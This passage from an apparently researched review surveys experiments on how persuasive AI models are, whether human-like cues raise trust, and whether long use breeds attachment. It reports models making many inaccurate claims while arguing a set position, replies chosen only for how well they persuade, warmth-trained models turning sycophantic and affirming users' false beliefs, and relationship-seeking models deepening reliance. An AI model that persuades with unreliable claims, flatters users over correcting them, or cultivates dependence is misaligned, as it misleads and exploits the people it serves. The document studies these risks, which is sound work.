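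The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points. They made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model instructed to supply more facts may run out of accurate ones. Selecting replies only for persuasion made Llama less accurate although nobody had asked it to lie, which supports the view that training and incentives are the main source of risk.

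### Voters in three countries

Preferences for well-known candidates should be harder to change than opinions on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before three national elections. According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, they recruited more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale, then chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

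The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles also changed people's preferences. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about a third of the shift persisted.

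These results do not necessarily conflict with Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaign contact has no average effect on general election votes. A move of 3.9 points on a preference scale does not mean that 3.9 percent of voters changed sides. Lin and colleagues also measured the main effect right after a chat, two months before the vote, and Kalla and Broockman found that early persuasion can work and then fade.

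Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so knowing this did not fully protect them. It also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models can spread more inaccuracies for one side than for the other, even when instructed to be truthful.

### Models against human persuaders

Many comparisons between AI and people use human persuaders who have little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid human persuaders for success (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 2025). In their first experiment, 1,242 people served as quiz takers or persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly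 assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Claude was better at both helping and misleading people:

| | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
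| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Human persuader | 78% | 62% |

People who worked alone got 70 percent right.

In a second experiment, the language model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at misleading people. Whether AI is more persuasive than paid humans therefore depends on the model.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead fell by about one point with each question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. After staying confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, quiz takers became less willing to follow it on later questions. Human persuaders did not lose influence this way.

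This fits Mercier's argument that people check the reliability of their sources. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also fits it. In that experiment, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. But unlike a quiz taker who knows the answer, many people who ask an assistant for advice cannot tell when it is misleading them.

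Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited stronger human opponents for the AI models. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with AI models or human persuaders, without being told which. The researchers offered the best persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy issues for the contest and spent about eight hours on paid research.

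| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. A tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards the debaters used more facts, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

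The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a very good human debater, which is evidence against a new psychological mechanism. This result better fits the view that AI worsens existing vulnerabilities by doing more of what human persuaders already do. But the experiment did not compare the AI with a leaflet, which could also contain 37 claims, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the AI choosing facts that answered the person's objections.

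The setting did not favour the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and who were talking to strangers. Experienced salespeople, or a friend or doctor the person already trusted, might have done better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* notes that earlier comparisons between AI and people had conflicting results, and that differences in context explain much of the disagreement.

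### Why findings on personalisation conflict

Many warnings about AI persuasion are based on the assumption that a model becomes much more persuasive when it has information about the person it is talking to. The main experiments appear to have produced conflicting results on this.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found evidence that personalized messages are more persuasive, based on four studies with 1,788 people. In one, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts. Participants said which advertisement they found more effective and then took a personality test. Extraverts tended to prefer the extravert version. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted preferences, but agreeableness did not. In a further test, telling people that an AI had written the advertisements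 for particular personalities did not significantly weaken the effect.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to live debates against either another person or GPT-4. They gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its position. GPT-4 had no significant advantage without it.

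The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. But in September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

| Study | Personal information | Format | Outcome | Result |
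|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, the iPhone test | Personality traits | Written advertisements | Which advertisement people preferred | People preferred the matching version for three of four traits |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Ten-minute debate | Change in agreement | Higher with the information, but not significantly |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Initial opinion and reasons, and in some tests demographic and political details | Chat averaging nine minutes | Agreement from 0 to 100 | Gain of 0.4 points |

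The results conflict less than they seem to, because the iPhone test didn't measure whether people's opinions changed. An extravert may prefer an advertisement about parties without becoming more likely to buy the phone. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which also found an effect of matching messages to personality, asked people how persuasive political advertisements seemed rather than measuring whether their opinions changed.

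Sample size explains more of the conflict. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, and their corrected estimate is compatible with personal information doing anything from slightly reducing the odds of persuasion to more than doubling them. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a gain of less than half a point, which the smaller study would almost certainly have missed.

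The type of conversation may matter too. A chatbot with no background information still learns about a person from what they write, so a demographic profile may add little. In the debates, GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and knowing which argument to choose may be more useful when there is room for only one.

Hackenburg and Margetts had earlier found that political messages did not become more persuasive when a model tailored them to people's demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree that this does not prove personalisation ineffective, because they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it. These studies also did not test what Gabriel and colleagues fear most, an assistant drawing on worries that a user has confided over months.

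### Whether persuasion by facts is fair

If models persuade people mainly with facts, much of their influence could be rational persuasion. The quiz partly supports this, since people gave more correct answers when Claude argued for the truth. Models also tried storytelling and moral appeals, which worked less well than facts. But none of the eight strategies in the 2025 study relied on guilt, fear or flattery, so the results do not show that facts work better than manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues examine manipulative techniques more directly.

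Rational persuasion also requires that people can judge what they hear. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people thought the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. A typical 14-minute chat contained 37 claims, which left a person about 23 seconds for each one, including the time to read and reply.

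The researchers don't know why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add some weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument the reader cares about. In both cases, people could be reasoning about what they read, but they may instead treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A model that exploited this shortcut by listing many unreliable claims would come close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

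The reward model in the 2025 study ranked replies only by how much they would change someone's mind. On Klenk's account, choosing replies this way is manipulation, even when the chosen reply is true, because it is indifferent to reasons. The same objection applies to a human debater who says whatever wins.

The persuaders in these experiments all argued for a set position, so they presented only one side even when their claims were true. This is a bigger problem when a user asks an assistant for impartial advice, as in the insurance comparison, than in an open debate, where people expect one-sided arguments.

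### From a survey answer to an action

Moving a slider on a survey costs people nothing, so in the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each person chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

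Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can affect what people do with real money. However, people may give away part of a small bonus more readily than their own savings. The canvassers also had to work by text, without the voice and physical presence that might have helped them.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations full of facts were less effective at producing political action. The model that most changes people's survey answers may therefore not be the best at getting them to sign a petition.

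Most of the effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the people who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their chat, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. The small remaining change in attitudes suggests that some people had changed their minds, rather than giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

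All these experiments used volunteers, and most paid them. In the 2025 study, participants chose to stay for seven turns on average, although they could have left after two and still received their fee. But payment helped recruit them. Few people would otherwise seek out 14 minutes of political argument with a chatbot, and people who avoid such studies might respond differently.

An ordinary assistant already has its users' attention, but it normally has no instructions to change their minds on a particular issue. The experiments show what models can do when someone gives them that goal. They provide less evidence about how often persuasion happens in everyday use, or whether the effects would build up over many conversations.

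## Whether human-likeness makes an assistant more influential

The persuasion experiments mostly varied the model's arguments, the length of the conversation and the information the model had about the person. To test whether seeming human adds to a model's influence, an experiment has to keep the arguments the same and change only the human-like cues.

For example, researchers could test two versions of an insurance assistant that recommend the same policy for the same reasons. One is called Alex, writes informally and sympathises with the user about last winter's storm. The other has no name and keeps to the facts of the policy. The researchers would then measure how human each version seemed, how much users trusted it, and how much their opinion of the policy changed.

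Researchers would need to measure perceived human-likeness, trust and opinions because the human-like cues could fail to influence users at any of these stages. Users might not notice the cues, might find Alex human without trusting it, or might trust Alex and still choose another policy. Measuring only trust could not show that anyone changed their mind. If nobody did, data on opinions alone could not explain why.

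Researchers can also vary each cue separately. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) combined two names ("bot#156" or "David"), two pictures (a computer or a photo of a person) and two styles of communication to make eight versions of a chatbot. Testing combinations matters because cues can work against each other. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) cites research in which people found a human face with a synthetic voice, or the reverse, stranger and less trustworthy than a matching pair.

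The hardest part of testing the effect of human-likeness is keeping the arguments the same in a live chat, because a model told to be friendly may also make different claims.

### Making a chatbot seem more human

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested whether human-like cues increase trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues did the work at Google Research, so their employer had a commercial interest in the answer.

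The researchers began by asking 1,100 people in ten countries what had made the chatbot GPT-4o seem human or not. People most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (22.5 percent). Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, yet 75 percent rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it in a questionnaire. Questionnaires may therefore prompt people to attribute qualities to a chatbot that they would not have thought of on their own.

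In the main experiment, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied two sets of cues. The first was a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and uneven reply times. The second was warmth, empathy, friendly follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. All the participants knew they were talking to a language model.

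The version with both sets of cues scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. People also wrote more to it, by a margin that researchers usually consider small (Cohen's *d* = 0.25, meaning the gap between the two groups' averages was a quarter of the typical spread of individual scores).

Participants did not trust the human-like version more. In a game with real rewards, they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the amounts were almost the same for both versions (*d* = 0.002). The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of *d* = 0.2. Participants also did not rate the human-like version as more competent or intelligent, which may explain the lack of a difference in trust.

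The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like cues increased reported trust, while in Japan the version with a human-like design but no added warmth reduced it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about any one country because each version had only about 100 participants per country.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can seem more human without seeming more trustworthy. But the experiment did not involve persuasion, and entrusting points to a chatbot in a game is different from following its advice about a medicine or a loan.

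### Changing the tone and the label

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the ideal experiment because it measured changes in belief. Its 955 participants believed either a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject. Each discussed that belief for two rounds with GPT-4o, which argued against it using facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Separately, they gave the model either a neutral or a human-like tone.

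Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and in the other claims by 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference, and a further statistical analysis strongly favoured the conclusion that they had no effect. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not significantly change how people judged their own conflicts.

One weakness is that "expert" only implies a person. In comments at the end of the study, 45 percent of the expert group described their partner as human, while 21 percent suspected an AI. The result stayed the same when the researchers left out the people who suspected an AI.

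Written messages allow stricter control because everyone can read the same words. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

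The messages increased support by 9.7 points on average. The effect was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger, so there may be no difference. The effect differed by only 0.1 points between messages with the AI label and messages with no label. This comparison is more relevant to laws that require AI labels, since text by people usually has no label. Among older participants, however, messages with the AI label were less persuasive than those with the human label.

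False information seems to influence people's reasoning whether they think a human or an AI wrote it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total, found this with a misleading article.

A more recent experiment found that the label had a clear effect. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in Britain and the United States who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. The final sample of 554 included a control group that chatted about the fire service. The others debated with Claude Sonnet 4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers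 added backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by 13 points among those who thought they were debating a person (*d* = 0.30). Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because people are warier of AI on health matters, and because public attitudes to AI had become more cautious by the time of their study.

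The way the researchers selected participants may have exaggerated the difference. They removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and those who remained may have been more trusting than average. The two groups were similar in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers did not compare how trusting they were.

Even if the difference is real, it does not show that human-like cues make an AI more persuasive when people know it is an AI. A second model had rewritten the replies in a human-like style for both groups, so the groups differed in whether they believed a person was writing. An AI may therefore gain influence by passing as a person, even if a human-like style adds none when people know it is an AI. Ballot and colleagues point out that this gives people who want to mislead others a reason to hide that their messages come from an AI.

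### Training models to be warmer

These experiments try to change a model's manner without changing its arguments. When a company trains an assistant to be warm, what the assistant says can change too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that this training also makes models say more false things (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026).

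The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer while preserving its meaning and facts. Their instructions included acknowledging the user's feelings, using "we" and writing as if to a trusted friend. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

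The researchers tested the models on general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models gave wrong answers between 4 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the smallest increase on trivia (4.9 points) and the largest on medical questions (8.6 points). The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

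On their website, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models say this is a hoax, but a warm model may call coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, some expressed admiration for the model, and some stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

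| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A user who feels low and mentions a false belief is therefore especially likely to get sympathy and agreement from a warm model instead of the correction they need.

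Retraining can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on these tests could therefore miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

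The reason the warm models made more errors is unclear, since the rewriting instructions were to preserve the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns warmth from human text may also learn to avoid disagreement. Alternatively, human raters may have already taught the models to put pleasantness before accuracy. If either explanation is right, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, might help.

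The study measured the models' errors but did not test whether users believed them. Its findings still make the null results on tone less reassuring. If people believe a warm assistant as much as a cold one, they will still end up with more false beliefs from the warm one, because it tells them more falsehoods.

### Liking, competence and obligation

Human-like cues could increase an assistant's influence in at least three ways. A user might accept what the assistant says because they like it, think it is competent, or feel they owe it something.

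The evidence that liking an assistant affects people's behaviour is fairly good. People in the six-country experiment wrote more to the human-like chatbot, and participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering advice as better. But flattery changes what a model says as well as its tone, and changing the tone alone did not affect people's judgements. Liking therefore seems to have more effect on how much people talk to an assistant than on whether they believe it. Longer conversations could still increase an assistant's influence by giving it time to make more claims.

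There is better evidence that perceived competence increases influence. In *Artificial Influence? Comparing AI and Human Persuasion in Reducing Belief Certainty*, 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief discussed it with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. The researchers told each person they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the subject, or another participant who disagreed with them. The supposed expert reduced people's certainty significantly more than the supposed participant did. The effect of the ChatGPT label was not significantly different from that of the participant label.

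The fellow participant was supposedly human too, so the expert's advantage probably came from expertise rather than from being human. A name and a warm manner did not make people think GPT-4o was more competent, so an assistant that writes like a doctor may gain more influence than one that writes like a friend, even if the friend seems more human.

Obligation has the least evidence. De Freitas and colleagues found that guilt did not explain why people stayed to answer a pleading companion chatbot. The politeness that Nass and colleagues observed towards computers could be a weak form of obligation, though it only affected ratings. A direct test would have two chatbots make the same argument, with only one expressing sadness and helplessness. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) varied emotional expression in this way to study how people behave towards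 chatbots. The same method could test whether people also change their opinions for a chatbot they feel sorry for.

### Trust in machines that seem impartial

Human-likeness could also make an assistant less persuasive. People may trust a machine because it seems to have no political side, no pride and nothing to gain. They may also find it easier to admit a mistake to a machine, because they worry less about being judged.

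Ballot and colleagues based their failed prediction on earlier research that supports this view. In some of those studies, Republicans with strong party loyalties rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were attributed to an AI. In another, corrections about COVID-19 triggered less motivated reasoning (judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion) when people thought the corrections came from an AI rather than from human experts.

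Salvi and colleagues also found in their debate experiment that participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving towards its position than those who thought it was human. But participants made this guess after the debate. They may have been more willing to agree with a machine, or they may have found an argument convincing and then guessed that a machine had written it.

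*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on economic misconceptions that directly tested whether seeming impartial makes ChatGPT more persuasive. Before the chat, some of the 2,144 participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This warning reduced ChatGPT's effect on participants' beliefs by 28 percent, and a milder version reduced it by 23 percent. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so inattention alone does not explain the smaller effect.

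Seeming impartial therefore makes an assistant more persuasive, although most of ChatGPT's effect remained despite the warning. The experiment varied the assistant's supposed politics, not its manner, so it does not show that an assistant loses this advantage by seeming human.

People don't always regard machines as more impartial, either. Participants in the COVID-19 experiment judged the AI to be less neutral than the supposed human and a greater threat to their freedom to decide. The human label was 5.9 points more effective, and the difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for 3.9 of those points. However, participants rated neutrality after the debate, so some may have called the AI biased because it had just argued against them.

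Other research also finds a preference for human sources. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study in which people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when they did not know the source, but preferred the agency's messages when they did. Gallegos and colleagues point out that such ratings do not always predict what persuades people. Still, the ratings suggest that any advantage machines have from seeming impartial depends on the subject and on current public opinion of AI.

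### How much of the chain the experiments confirm

The argument that human-likeness leads to manipulation assumes that human-like cues make people trust an assistant, and that this trust leads them to disclose information and defer to it. Experiments confirm that such cues make a chatbot seem more human and increase engagement, but have not shown that they generally increase trust. Where researchers varied tone and measured beliefs or judgements, the human-like version had no significant advantage.

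These results are evidence against the strong claim that a friendly name and manner are enough to make people believe an assistant. They are weaker evidence against Gabriel and colleagues' claim that people grow attached to an assistant and someone then exploits that attachment. The experiments on cues and labels used text and lasted minutes, and no participant had a history with the chatbot. A voice might have stronger effects than an emoji, and people may respond differently when they are lonely or frightened than when they are discussing food.

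Testing the final step, from trust to manipulation, is ethically difficult because researchers would have to let an assistant mislead people who had come to trust it. A quiz like the one Liu and colleagues used could be a fairly harmless way to do this. Participants could spend several weeks with either a warm or a plain assistant, then take a quiz in which the assistant sometimes argues for the wrong answer. Afterwards, the researchers could correct the false answers and pay everyone in full. If the warm assistant misled people more often than the plain one did with the same arguments, that would be direct evidence that human-likeness makes people easier to manipulate.

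## Whether long use produces attachment and dependence

Attachment to an assistant here means an emotional bond that makes separation painful. Dependence means relying on the assistant even when it brings little benefit or crowds out better things. Both develop over weeks or months, so the single-session experiments on persuasion and human-like cues could not have detected them.

A single session can also be misleading about the effects of long use. Users may enjoy a warm companion at first because it is new, then tire of it by the third week. If the chats replace evenings with friends, the harm may not appear until the friends stop calling.

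Studies that follow existing users for a long time have a different weakness, because people choose how much they use a chatbot. If heavy users are lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. To separate these explanations, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow them for weeks.

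### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together. A companion paper led by OpenAI, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), describes the same trial and adds an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it had a commercial interest in the results.

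Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some could only type, while others had a voice mode that the researchers had instructed to be either engaging or emotionally distant. Some participants were given personal topics, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others were given practical topics, such as budgeting, and the rest had no set topic. The three modes and three kinds of task made nine groups of about 109 people each.

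The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use. The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports that the assigned conditions, such as an engaging voice or a month of personal conversation, had no significant effect on any of the four. A small effect could easily have gone undetected in groups of this size.

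The companion paper was more favourable to voice. It reported that people using either voice mode were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for how long each person had used ChatGPT. But this adjustment weakens the comparison, because the mode people were randomly assigned may have affected how long they used it. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, comparing people with equal usage time removes part of the voice's effect.

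Across groups, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Dropout is another problem. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who found the chatbot useless or the daily task a burden may have been more likely to leave.

The most widely repeated finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and to socialise less at the end of the study. Most participants used it for little more than the required 140 minutes, but a few used it far more. Among the tenth of participants who used it most, socialising fell significantly, and dependence and problematic use rose significantly.

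These are correlations, even though they come from a randomised trial, because participants chose the extra hours themselves. Losing a job, for example, might have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to see friends less. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for an hour a day and others for five minutes, which would raise ethical problems if they expected the hour to do harm.

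### Heavy users outside the laboratory

Averages can also hide a small group of people who respond very differently from everyone else. Phang and colleagues looked for such a group in more than three million real conversations. To protect privacy, they had a language model, rather than a person, read each conversation and answer set questions about it, such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name.

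They then examined about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most rarely or never showed most of the emotional signs that the model was used to detect. Each sign appeared regularly among the tenth of users who showed it most, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time the signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, but they increased for a small number of users. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives had caused the increase.

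A small share of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. The service had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem affecting one in a thousand would affect over 400,000 people.

A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. It reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more at the second survey. Continued heavy engagement was associated with lower well-being, and time spent with people in person seemed to account for most of this link.

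The links were weak. Users whose engagement at follow-up was one standard deviation higher reported, on average, about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each standard deviation of in-person time was associated with a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two figures gives a link of only about 0.02 standard deviations between engagement and well-being through in-person time.

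The direction of causation is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues controlled for people's initial well-being, which rules out some alternative explanations. But they measured engagement, in-person time and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so chatbots may have replaced friends, or people who had lost friends during the year may have turned to chatbots. Continued use was not inevitable either, since 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using Character.AI.

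### Changing how strongly a model seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, preprint) comes closest to the experiment that the theory of socioaffective alignment calls for. Kirk also led the paper that proposed the theory. The researchers controlled how much a model behaved like someone seeking a friend and observed the effects over a month.

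The researchers changed the behaviour of a version of Llama with a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences it had never had and show interest in the user as a friend would. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers set the strength at five levels from −1 to +1, with zero leaving the model unchanged. Participants could not override this setting by asking the model to behave differently as easily as they could override a written instruction.

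The 2,028 participants were British adults who talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and varied whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

The differences below are between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. For measures that participants answered repeatedly, the differences are averaged over the month. All scales run from 0 to 100.

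| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance, including acting on the model's advice | +2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |

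Participants found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time. They first rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because they had warmed to the relationship-avoiding versions. Over the month, participants also felt less understood but sadder at parting, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. They classify 23 percent of participants as wanting the model more over time while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern.

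"Dependency" may be too strong a word. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, and people can feel sad at the end of an evening class without being dependent on it. The classification was based on trends in a few ratings, not a clinical diagnosis. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, the study is much better evidence of attachment than a survey of people who chose a companion for themselves.

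Attachment peaked at a moderate friendliness setting of 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers tested 100 commercial and freely available models and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of about 0.28. Models had become more relationship-seeking since 2023, and if that trend continued, they would move closer to the setting that produced the most attachment.

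Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but its memory mostly had no effect on their attachment or well-being. Friendly versions without memory also seemed more personalised to them than cold ones, so a warm manner may explain much of why users feel known.

A month of daily use produced no measurable improvement in psychological or social health. The difference in emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being) between users of the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the friendlier versions, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The researchers suspect this reflects a missed opportunity more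 than direct harm, because the personal group did about as well as people who had only one conversation. However, they had not randomly assigned people to the single conversation or the month of daily use.

These results partly address the argument that human-likeness makes users easier to manipulate, which includes the steps that users confide in a model and rely on it. Human-like cues did not generally increase trust in the short experiments, but over a month they made people slightly more willing to confide in a model and rely on it. The steering changed what the model said as well as its tone, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of tone as strictly as an experiment with fixed arguments would. The trial also didn't test whether attached users were easier to mislead.

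The trial also fits the view that training on short-term approval is to blame. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated how much users would enjoy the friendly versions a month later.

### Relief and dependence together

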